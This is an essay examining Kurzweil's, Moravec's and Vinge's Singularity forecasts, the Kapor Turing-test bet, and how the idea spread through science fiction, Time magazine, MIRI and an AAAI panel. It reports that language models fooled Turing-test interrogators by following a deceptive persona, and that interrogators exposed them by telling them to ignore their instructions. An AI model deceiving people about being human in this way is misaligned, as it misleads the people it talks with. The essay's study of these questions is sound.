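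The method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that equally efficient programs exist for all its other functions. Moravec used chess as a check. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined moves at a speed equivalent to 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent way to measure that fraction, and if Deep Blue had needed only a tenth of the speed to win, he could have called one three-hundredth equally plausible.

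Kurzweil counted connections instead. In 2001 he took 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections for each neuron and 200 calculations a second at each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (cps).

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, partly because Moravec estimated the computation an efficient program would need to do the brain's work, while Kurzweil estimated the computation the brain itself performs. Kurzweil called his figure conservatively high and added that even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift the date by relatively few years.

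### The curve and the year 2023

To get from the brain to a date, Kurzweil fitted a formula to his 49 machines:

log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

For 2023 the exponent on 3.4 is 1.23, and 3.4^1.23 is about 4.505. Multiplying by six gives 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves 16.03. This is the power of ten, so $1,000 should buy about 10^16 cps. The curve reaches 2 × 10^16 late in the year.

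| Year | cps per $1,000 on the formula | What Kurzweil compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | |
| 1950 | 1.2 | |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | one human brain |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | all human brains |

On this curve the doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2001 to ten and a half months in 2026, which is why Kurzweil could worry so little about the accuracy of his estimate of the brain's power. If a brain were ten billion times as powerful as he thought, the date would move by only 26 years, from 2023 to 2049. With a steady doubling every two years, the same error would delay it by 66 years.

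He also assumed that from 2000 on, computers would mostly do the simple calculations of a neural network, which he thought would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones. He estimated that this would bring the $1,000 brain forward by about six years. Without it, the same curve would put the date at 2029. But the formula has no hundredfold jump in 2000, so it isn't clear whether its later values count ordinary calculations or the simpler ones.

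Hardware has fallen short of Kurzweil's formula. With inflation, his $1,000 comes to about $1,900 today, close to the $1,999 at which Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025. Nvidia rates the card at about 10^14 operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic, the normal precision for graphics. In 4-bit arithmetic, which is very coarse but good enough for running many neural networks, the rating is about 3.4 × 10^15, assuming the chip can skip half the multiplications. The formula's value for 2026 is about a thousand times the first figure and about thirty times the second. The curve passed those two levels in 2016 and 2021, so the card was about eight and a half years behind it in 32-bit arithmetic and about three and a half years behind in 4-bit.

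Computing did keep getting cheaper quickly. The increase from the formula's 2.5 billion in 2000 to the card's 32-bit rating is about fifteen doublings in 25 years, or one every twenty months. Counting 4-bit operations shortens the doubling time to about fifteen months, but part of that gain comes from less precise arithmetic. Neither figure shows the ever shorter doubling time that Kurzweil's curve requires.

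*The Age of Spiritual Machines* had predicted the same computing power by 2019, at a somewhat higher price. *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, compared the predicted 20 million billion calculations a second with the 11 trillion performed by an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000. The post put the shortfall at about a thousandfold, but its figures give a factor closer to two thousand. The comparison is unfair to Kurzweil, because graphics cards already offered far more calculations per dollar than a luxury desktop.

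Moravec's lower target has held up better. A thousand dollars in 1998 is worth about $2,000 now, enough to buy one of the same Nvidia cards at its launch price. The card performs almost exactly the 100 trillion operations a second he specified. A graphics card's multiplications are more specialised than the instructions he had in mind, but the hardware half of his forecast has turned out about right.

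### Where 2045 and 2029 come from

The year 2045 comes from a separate calculation of the world's total computing power in *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it from several pages of the book. Here is the calculation with the multiplication filled in.

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 cps.
2. The world by then spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
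3. Each year's new machines therefore add at least 10^26 cps.
4. All living human brains together also perform about 10^26 cps.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 cps, so the machines built each year have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
6. That is enough to transform human capability profoundly, so this is the Singularity.

Steps 1 and 5 together require computing power per dollar to grow a billionfold in about fourteen years, which is thirty doublings, or one every five to six months. Under the 2001 formula, the same growth takes almost 23 years, and $1,000 buys only about 2 × 10^24 cps in 2045. The book predicts 10^17 cps per $1,000 later than the essay does, but 10^26 earlier.

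Kurzweil's choice of a billion as the multiple in the last step matters even more. He says the early 2030s won't qualify because intelligence will not yet have expanded enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why adding machine intelligence equal to all of humanity's every year wouldn't already be disruptive. The Singularity would come in the early 2030s if equality were enough, and around 2040 if it took a millionfold excess. A billion works better as an upper bound, by which something drastic ought to have happened already. AI Impacts also notes that the argument compares one year's production of machines with the whole stock of human brains, though this makes little difference if machines wear out in a few years.

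Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge chats by text with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. By then, he argued, both the hardware and the software for human-level intelligence would exist. For the software he relied on neuroscience, where the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and researchers were quickly turning the new data into working models. AI Impacts accepts that this would make software progress fast "in some sense", but points out that Kurzweil never measures the progress in years or compares it with the hardware. He shows that the software is advancing but not how much work remains, so his argument would support 2050 about as well as 2029.

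### Vinge's window

Vinge did much less arithmetic. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims "for the last thirty years", and Vinge wanted a fixed deadline. He also thought that writing the software would probably involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

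No superhuman mind arrived before Vinge's window opened, and the window closes in a little over four years. In the paper's abstract he set a tighter deadline, writing that the "technological means to create superhuman intelligence" would exist within thirty years, or by March 2023. It is hard to say whether he missed it. The leading systems of late 2026 are trained neural networks, a technique people already had in 2023, and they outperform most people at many intellectual tasks. If a later system of this kind turns out to be superhuman in general, Vinge's defenders could say that the means existed in time. The window is easier to check because it concerns the arrival of a superhuman mind. But Vinge said only that an arrival outside it would surprise him and gave no probability, so it is unclear how much an arrival in 2032 would count against him.

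### Scoring the predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil made many more checkable claims than Vinge. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes daily life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed his 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent. *futurist predictions* points out that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated this figure as a "stunning 86% accuracy rate".

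Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided the same material into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, did the same. He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, with the results given in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

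| Predictions for | Scored by | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and his assessors comes from how he interprets his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and scored this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He had also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and pointed out that some army units had them. Translating telephones missed the June 2009 date he checked but were on sale by December. He counted predictions that missed by up to a few years as "essentially correct", arguing that his book gave decades,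 not years. That is a reasonable way to read a book about the future, but allowing several extra years makes a prediction much easier to get right.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* makes a related complaint about a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If the spread of small devices counts as disappearing, the article argues, computers had already disappeared when he spoke, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. Kurzweil had been more definite in 2002, when he said in *Accelerating Intelligence* that by 2009 glasses and contact lenses would write images on people's retinas, and going to a website would mean entering a virtual world.

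The volunteers' figures have problems too. The percentages depend on how Armstrong divided the text into separate predictions. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, and wondered why the easy one should count as much as the hard one. Many of the predictions are also variations on a single claim about cheaper computers, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Nobody scored other forecasters from the 1990s for comparison. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance for claims this specific, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment."

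The errors in the 2019 list are more informative than the total. Five statements were rated simply false by every volunteer who assessed them, and all five concerned lifelike virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images or a fully convincing sense of touch. Carbon nanotube circuits didn't arrive either, but speech recognition and machine translation did, mostly just a few years before the deadline. Two other statements, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, were false in 2019. They seemed to come true in 2020 because a pandemic closed schools and offices, while the technology stayed much the same.

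### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

One of Kurzweil's predictions is the subject of a bet with rules and a referee. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that the $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the procedure. Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, by text. Each interview lasts two hours. All the candidates try to seem human and may lie about their lives. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also equal or beat those of at least two of the three people.

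If no median ranks tied, a machine exactly as humanlike as the people would fail the second test half the time, since it would have to finish in the top two of four. The first test is easier to pass by luck. A machine with a 30 percent chance of fooling each judge would fool at least two of three about 22 percent of the time. A session must include at least three trials, which would reduce the effect of luck, but the general rules leave the number the computer has to win to a committee with one member from each side and a third from the middle ground.

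### Five minutes and two hours

In 2025 a machine passed a much shorter test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 students and paid online workers. An interrogator spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and an AI system side by side, then chose which was human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s included to check that they were paying attention, 23 percent of the time.

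The two successful models were told to play a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture and mostly answers in fewer than five words. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games and Llama 38 percent. Jones and Bergen reply that a model which can take on a persona when asked really has the ability, and that each win meant seeming more human than an actual person. This is a fair point about deception, but the interrogators tested for little else. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and interrogators often explained their verdicts by style, such as a typing error. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which compared people with GPT-4 and GPT-5, likewise found that differences in language predicted the interrogators' choices.

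Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would make the right identification no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not his criterion for passing. GPT-4.5 fulfilled the forecast about 25 years late. Even without the persona, interrogators were right only 64 percent of the time.

GPT-4.5 would not necessarily win Kurzweil his bet. Kapor's judges have two hours with each candidate, and the persona of a teenager who says almost nothing is hard to keep up for that long without seeming evasive. The interrogators who did best in the short test made strange remarks or told the witness to ignore its instructions, and two hours leave time for both. More text doesn't always make a machine easier to detect, however. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared real group discussions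 with ones that language models had written, and identified the human version 61 percent of the time. The length of the discussion made no significant difference, though participants were reading finished texts and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

Software might be better than people at recognizing other software in conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment into a test for automated judges. Kapor and Kurzweil had already excluded such judges by requiring human judges who work without help from machines.

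When supporters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman claimed in 2014 that it had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil rejected this and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. By that standard, a pass in a five-minute test shouldn't satisfy him either.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters on the platform Metaculus mostly side with Kurzweil. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) concerns this wager, and in September 2025 its 524 forecasters gave him an 85 percent chance of winning. On a separate question about when an AI would pass a long test with informed, adversarial judges, the median answer was April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033. The agreement with Kurzweil's date is less independent than it looks, because the first question used the deadline he had set.

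Forecasters give much later dates for harder events. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Opinions may have shifted since then, but much of the eighteen-year difference comes from the question, because a machine can hold a convincing conversation long before it can run a laboratory or fit a kitchen. Kurzweil treats passing the Turing test as proof of general human-level intelligence, so he would expect the two events to be closer together than the researchers do.

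### The right date by another road

Even if a computer wins the bet in 2029, Kurzweil will have been wrong about how its software would be developed. He favoured copying the brain. Researchers would cut a frozen brain into very thin slices and record every connection, scanners would later record the connections in living brains, and eventually his blood-cell-sized robots would map the brain from inside. In 2002 he expected billions of these robots to be at work in people's brains by 2029. With three years to go, nobody has built them or mapped every connection in a human brain.

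Engineers instead trained very large networks on text, which Kurzweil had treated as a secondary route. He had expected computers to read and understand by the 2010s and then to work through all the world's literature. Moravec came even closer to what happened in 1998, when he imagined large factory computers working through huge sets of examples and distilling the results into programs, which the manufacturer would copy into many cheaper machines.

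The trained networks also needed less computing to hold a conversation than either man estimated for a brain. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Producing one word or piece of a word takes about two operations per parameter, so at twenty pieces a second, faster than anyone types, the model performs about 1.6 × 10^13 operations a second. That is a sixth of Moravec's figure and less than a thousandth of Kurzweil's. A machine can therefore pass for a person in a short exchange with less computing than either estimate, but this doesn't show that the estimates were too high, because a brain does much more than chat.

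The $1,000 threshold mattered less than they expected. Moravec had chosen it because he couldn't see why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to produce one artificial person when the world already had billions of real ones. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Hanson challenged the hardware argument by asking whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If it did, one could speed things up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies later did something like the first half of this when they trained single models on enormous machines, which paid because copies of one finished model could serve millions of customers. Moravec had described such copying himself but didn't apply it to his threshold.

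Two of Kurzweil's errors therefore partly cancelled out. A dollar bought less computing than he projected, which would have delayed the machines, but companies spent far more than $1,000 on each system, which brought them forward. The 2045 date requires thirty more doublings in computing power per dollar, at a pace that even his 2001 formula doesn't reach by then. Higher spending can't make up the difference for long, because world spending on computing can't outgrow the world economy indefinitely.

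## How the idea reached a wide public

A 2011 magazine cover made the year 2045 widely known, but it did not explain how the date was calculated. Science fiction readers had been reading about the Singularity since the 1980s, and futurists had argued about it by email for much of the 1990s. The idea changed a good deal as it passed between these audiences.

### A gentler version in *Analog*

In 1989 the writer Marc Stiegler brought the word "Singularity" to *Analog*, the magazine whose editor had once turned down Vinge's story about a superhuman. Author Wars' *Hypermedia and the Singularity* records a factual article by him in the January issue, and his story "The Gentle Seduction" followed in April. One of its characters explains Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up "will overwhelm us". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the passage,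 including a misprint that credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge". The explanation leaves out superhuman minds, which Vinge considered the cause of the rapid change.

The plot of Stiegler's story moves even further from Vinge. As Leveau-Vallier (2016) summarises it in *The Gentle Seduction*, the heroine meets computer headbands, nanobots, rejuvenation and finally immortality, one at a time. Each worries her until she tries it, and then the worry no longer seems to matter. Stiegler avoided the difficulty that had stopped Vinge in the 1960s, because a reader can follow one person through many small changes without understanding the end state in advance. But this also removes the barrier to understanding. The publisher describes the stories in Stiegler (1990), *The Gentle Seduction*, the collection that reprinted this one, as "about hope" and calls technology a "gentle seducer". Vinge's word,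 "singularity", was therefore already being used for a comfortable path to immortality ten years before Kurzweil had a bestseller on the subject.

According to Author Wars, the story was nominated for the *Locus* and *Analog* awards. Twenty-one years after the story first appeared, Dr. Dobb's offered it to an audience of programmers in *Marc Stiegler's Gentle Seduction*.

Other people in science fiction found the enthusiasm funny. In 1994 a writer in *Science Fiction Eye* described it as an illness whose sufferers thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996) expects people to control the Singularity as they learned to control fire. In MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), as the SF Encyclopedia notes, a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase that critics still use.

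### A free essay and an email list

Vinge's 1993 paper first reached general readers through *Whole Earth Review*, a countercultural magazine about tools and ideas, which printed a slightly changed version in its Winter 1993 issue. A notice at the top of Vinge's text let anyone reproduce it for noncommercial purposes, provided they copied all of it, and websites did, including one at Carnegie Mellon University. Because of this condition, anyone who found a copy also got Vinge's doubts and his account of how the forecast might fail. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* also mentions translations into Belorussian and Punjabi. However, these are hosted by a web-hosting guide and a discount-code company, and such firms often translated academic pages to get a link in return, so the translations are poor evidence that the paper had readers in those languages.

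The abstract of Vinge's paper was much easier to quote than the rest. In its first two sentences, he predicted without qualification that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He put his conditions in the body of the paper, so later journalists who made the Singularity sound certain could quote his opening lines in support.

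The Extropians, whose email list later hosted Hanson's debate, were among the most persistent readers. In 1996 they argued about how the change would come. Clemmensen (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, recalls that some members expected a "spike", an abrupt break that would probably start with a small group of people. Others expected a "swell", a slower change that would involve more people from the start. This disagreement resembles the later one about fast and slow takeoff. Clemmensen, who called himself the most radical of them, had predicted in May 1996 that the singularity would occur within a decade.

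Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer and a member of the list, made this discussion the core of a book, *The Spike* (1997). He added material on Moravec and Drexler and quoted many list members at length. Clemmensen enjoyed finding almost all the participants in the index. Broderick also gave general readers a date, "around 2050, or maybe even 2030".

Broderick's *The Spike* quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17. In *Review of "The Spike"* (Yudkowsky, 1997), he complained that Broderick had kept his dramatic conclusions and dropped the technical paragraphs leading up to them, though he accepted that nobody could fit forty pages into six. "Help... I've been popularized," he wrote. He now understood why writers of such books kept repeating themselves, because journalists would quote only the conclusions, so each one had to include a summary of its reasoning.

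Yudkowsky also thought Broderick spent too much time on life after the Singularity, which people could only guess at. He wanted them to work out how to get there instead. Broderick's choice was more natural for a popular book, since most readers want to know what will happen to them. Kurzweil made the same choice in his books on a much larger scale.

*The Spike* had a limited reach at first. Yudkowsky couldn't find a copy on sale in the United States, and according to Locus, the revised American edition came out only in 2001. That July, Kurzweil's website published *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001), which describes Vinge explaining his "disturbing theory" to a meeting of computer professionals in San Diego. In February, Molloy had sent the Extropians the full text of Kurzweil's summary of his next book, in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page* (Molloy, 2001). Kurzweil begins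 the summary by promising readers $40 trillion if they understand it. Molloy was replying to a subscriber who admitted that the essay had hooked him.

### Kurzweil's optimism and Joy's alarm

Kurzweil could reach people who would never join such a list. He was a successful inventor who had sold his first reading machine for the blind to Stevie Wonder and received the National Medal of Technology from President Clinton. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* became a bestseller in 1999. A November 2001 profile that Kurzweil reprinted on one of his sites summed up his next book's expected message about accelerating technology as "transformative, unstoppable, economically powerful, and cool".

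Kurzweil's book badly frightened one early reader, Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998, where Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would fuse with robots. Kurzweil gave Joy part of the unpublished book. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) says that the passage that troubled him most described people drifting into dependence on machines, handing over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy turned the page and found that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and injured one of Joy's friends. Kurzweil had quoted Kaczynski at length in an otherwise optimistic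 book.

Joy accepted that the technology was feasible, though he assumed slower growth in computing power than Kurzweil did. Until the previous year he had expected chips to stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010. Progress in molecular electronics then persuaded him that they could keep going for another thirty years, making computers a million times as powerful by 2030. That is twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months, whereas Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives roughly a billionfold increase over the same period. Joy thought a millionfold increase would be enough "to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec", so his alarm didn't depend on double exponential growth.

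Joy was most afraid of things that copy themselves, whether robots, engineered organisms or microscopic machines, and his warning did not depend on an intelligence explosion. A bomb goes off only once, but one self-replicating machine can become many. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, while an individual or a small group might be able to use the new technologies with knowledge alone. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, which he called relinquishment. His fear of what careless or malicious people could do with powerful tools was related to, but different from, Vinge's fear of minds greater than ours.

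When Joy told Danny Hillis, the co-founder of Thinking Machines, about his worries, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Stiegler's heroine had found the same thing. Joy wasn't reassured, and he had a point about self-replicating machines, because people can't get used to an accident that spreads faster than they can respond.

The Extropians replied within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on their website in May, accused Joy of ignoring people who had thought about these questions for years. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight would be better than relinquishment. Although organisers often put the two men on stage as optimist and pessimist, Kurzweil usually defended Joy's view that the technology was feasible.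 The pairing made for good debates, but it encouraged audiences to ask whether the coming change would be good or bad, rather than the more basic question of whether it would come at all.

*The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005. By January 2020 it had sold 255,000 copies and been printed in 17 languages, according to Kurzweil's website. The site gave no breakdown by year or country, and no independent source confirms the figures. If they are right, the book sold an average of about 18,000 copies a year for fourteen years. That is very good for a long book with many graphs, but most people who heard of the Singularity must have heard of it somewhere else.

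### The cover of *Time*

Many people learned of the idea from *Time*, whose issue of February 21, 2011 carried the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever* reported that every edition used the line, from the United States to Asia. *GQ* had put the Singularity on its cover in December 2009, but *Time* had far more authority. It also sold more than three million copies a week in the United States alone, over ten times the total sales that Kurzweil's website later claimed for his book.

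Lev Grossman's *2045*, published in *Time* in 2011, was largely a profile of Kurzweil. It repeated Bill Gates's praise of him as the best person Gates knew at predicting the future of AI. The Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology* noted that Grossman called the Singularity "a serious hypothesis". *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity*, in *Reason*, described the piece as respectful and asked whether reaching the cover of *Time* meant the subject had become mainstream or had passed its peak.

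Grossman's definition shows that Kurzweil's version of the idea had prevailed over Vinge's. Grossman described the moment when technological change becomes "so rapid and profound" that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Kurzweil had used almost the same words in the summary that Molloy posted ten years earlier. Vinge's paper attributes the change to the creation of greater-than-human minds, while Grossman's definition mentions only its speed and depth. Grossman also omitted Kurzweil's qualification that the break is only apparent.

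Time's cover line combined two of Kurzweil's forecasts. He had worked out the date 2045 from computing power alone. Separately, he expects superhuman AI and advanced nanotechnology to defeat ageing eventually, so that anyone who survives until then might live indefinitely. The cover presented 2045 as the year in which "man" stops dying. Time also told readers on its contents page that they were "fast approaching the moment when humans and machines merge".

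The mood had changed since Vinge's abstract, which asked whether people could avoid the singularity and, if not, whether they could guide it so as to survive. He subtitled the paper *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*. Vinge had denied that a superhuman machine would be humanity's tool, whereas Kurzweil, in his 2001 summary, expected superhuman intelligences to seem like "transcendent servants" to people who stayed biological. By 2011, survival meant that readers themselves might not have to die. The fixed date and confident tone were less of a change, since Vinge's paper already had both.

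Grossman's article traced the idea back to Vinge and Good, and Kurzweil had credited both men in 2001, but much of the press named only Kurzweil. The Week, in *TIME's report on our robotic future*, presented the Singularity as Kurzweil's belief, to which he had finally put a date. In April 2011 a writer in the *New Yorker* described what Kurzweil "calls 'the Singularity'" as the "'Matrix' moment" when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind. The idea had not reached everyone, however. In Catholic News Agency's *Of human value*, a columnist asked a friend with a degree from MIT about the Singularity, and the friend had never heard of it.

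Some enthusiasts openly defended the new meaning. *Singularity Defined and Refined* (Singularity Utopia, 2013), by a pseudonymous blogger, argued that people who coin words don't own them and that definitions improve with use, citing "awful", which once meant "full of awe". The blogger wrote for the website Singularity-2045, which promised a "technological utopia" without scarcity and aimed to bring it about sooner. Vinge, by contrast, had hoped that if the Singularity came, it would at least come slowly enough for people to prepare.

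Films also brought Kurzweil's ideas to the public. The documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) followed him on his lecture tours and dwelt on his hope of recreating his dead father with AI. He also helped to make a film of *The Singularity Is Near* (2010), which mixes interviews with a story about a virtual woman who seeks legal recognition as a person. The Hollywood film *Transcendence* (2014) brought back some of Vinge's fear of superhuman intelligence, though its superhuman mind starts out as a person, as Kurzweil would expect. Johnny Depp plays a researcher who tells an audience that some scientists speak of the Singularity but that he prefers his own term. After his wife and a friend copy his mind into a computer, he becomes so powerful that the government and his former colleagues join forces to destroy him.

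### An institute, a conference and a university

Yudkowsky had meanwhile acted on his complaint about *The Spike* and tried to influence how the Singularity would happen. The first message on his email list, SL4, went out in February 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on July 27 of that year. The organisation is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its history page lists the same three founders. *The Intelligent Universe*, a 2010 magazine report by Maisonneuve, mistakenly names a programmer called Tyler Emerson instead of the Atkinses.

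The Institute began with the aim of building superhuman AI faster, with funding from the Atkinses. The encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the Institute's focus on the risks of such AI to 2005. The change was more gradual than that date suggests, because Yudkowsky was already publicising "Friendly AI", AI that would reliably keep goals good for people, when the film *I, Robot* came out in 2004.

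Yudkowsky disagreed with Kurzweil about what people ought to do. According to Maisonneuve, he would stand up at Kurzweil's talks and ask whether the Singularity was good or bad and how anyone could affect it, and Kurzweil had no answer. Kurzweil had published a reply to Joy on guidelines and oversight, but its proposals concerned dangerous technologies in general, while Yudkowsky was asking how to build one particular machine so that it wouldn't destroy people. He accused Kurzweil of selling a "pseudo-Singularity", in which progress simply continues as it had for a century and delivers luxuries.

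Kurzweil nevertheless became an adviser to the Institute and then joined its board. The Institute needed his fame and contacts, and he gained a link to people organising around the idea. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a friend of Kurzweil's, gave the Institute money. In May 2006 it helped organise the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University.

The Summits brought the idea to academics and journalists in person. More than nine hundred people attended the fourth, in New York in 2009, where the speakers included the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the mathematician Stephen Wolfram. Participants' views varied. Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist who came to show support, had just written in a blog post that he was a Singularitarian who didn't believe in the Singularity. Ben Goertzel, a researcher at the Institute, told the magazine's reporter that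 he "wouldn't hesitate to annihilate" himself in favour of some amazing superbeing. In its official literature, the Institute wrote more cautiously of civilisation becoming "a genuinely nice place to live".

Singularity University had a much more practical message. Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, dates it to 2008 and names Kurzweil as a co-founder, alongside Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who later praised Kurzweil's accuracy. The university rented space at a NASA research centre in California and ran short courses but offered no ordinary degrees. Google was an early backer. Its slogan was about using "exponential technologies" to tackle the world's biggest challenges, and a manager could accept all of that without believing in superhuman minds. Vinge, lecturing there in 2012, still said only that he thought it "possible" that people would create or become creatures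 that surpass humans in every aspect of intelligence.

The press treated Kurzweil as the prophet of the Singularity, and in December 2012 Google, one of the companies best able to build the machines he predicted, hired him as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language. In the same month the Singularity Institute sold its name, its web address and the Summit to Singularity University. The institute renamed itself MIRI in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By July 2022 it had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy. MIRI now says that the default outcome of building smarter-than-human AI is human extinction, and it wants all AI development to stop until someone knows how to make such systems safe.

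## What the idea did to expectations

To show that Vinge or Kurzweil changed expectations, one would need people whose expectations changed after they encountered the idea of the Singularity, and some reason to think the idea caused the change. AI researchers and a few founders of technology companies have left a little evidence of this kind, but for the general public there are only polls about what people believe. Millions of people saw *Time*'s cover in 2011, and Google hired Kurzweil the following year, but neither fact shows that the idea changed what anyone expected. People can hear of a forecast without believing it, and they can believe it for reasons unrelated to the writer who made it famous.

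### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading computer scientists to study the long-term effects of their work on society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. After several months of discussion by email and phone, the group met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975.

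Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and they summarised its views in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). The members reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion. Overall, they were sceptical about such an explosion, about a "coming singularity", and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that discussed these questions suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Some members wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better and distinguish its possible forms, because technical work might show how likely each one was.

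Kurzweil helped put the Singularity on the panel's agenda, though the panel then rejected the idea. Horvitz and Selman treat his writings as perhaps the best expression of the utopian view. Some members thought non-experts felt a sense of urgency at the time, and the report's example is *The Singularity Is Near*, both the book and the forthcoming film. The chairs don't say that the book prompted the study, however, and two of the panel's three subgroups dealt with privacy, criminal uses of AI, legal liability and other matters that did not come from Kurzweil.

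About five years later, many researchers had changed their minds. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, Selman attributed this mainly to progress in machine perception, as systems were starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of work. He also thought the success of deep learning supported what he called Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", since the core ideas of deep learning dated from the 1980s but had needed far more computing power and data. He noted that many researchers had moved away from neural networks and had not predicted that success. On his account, laboratory results changed researchers' expectations, and the futurists had at most supplied a hypothesis that those results seemed to support.

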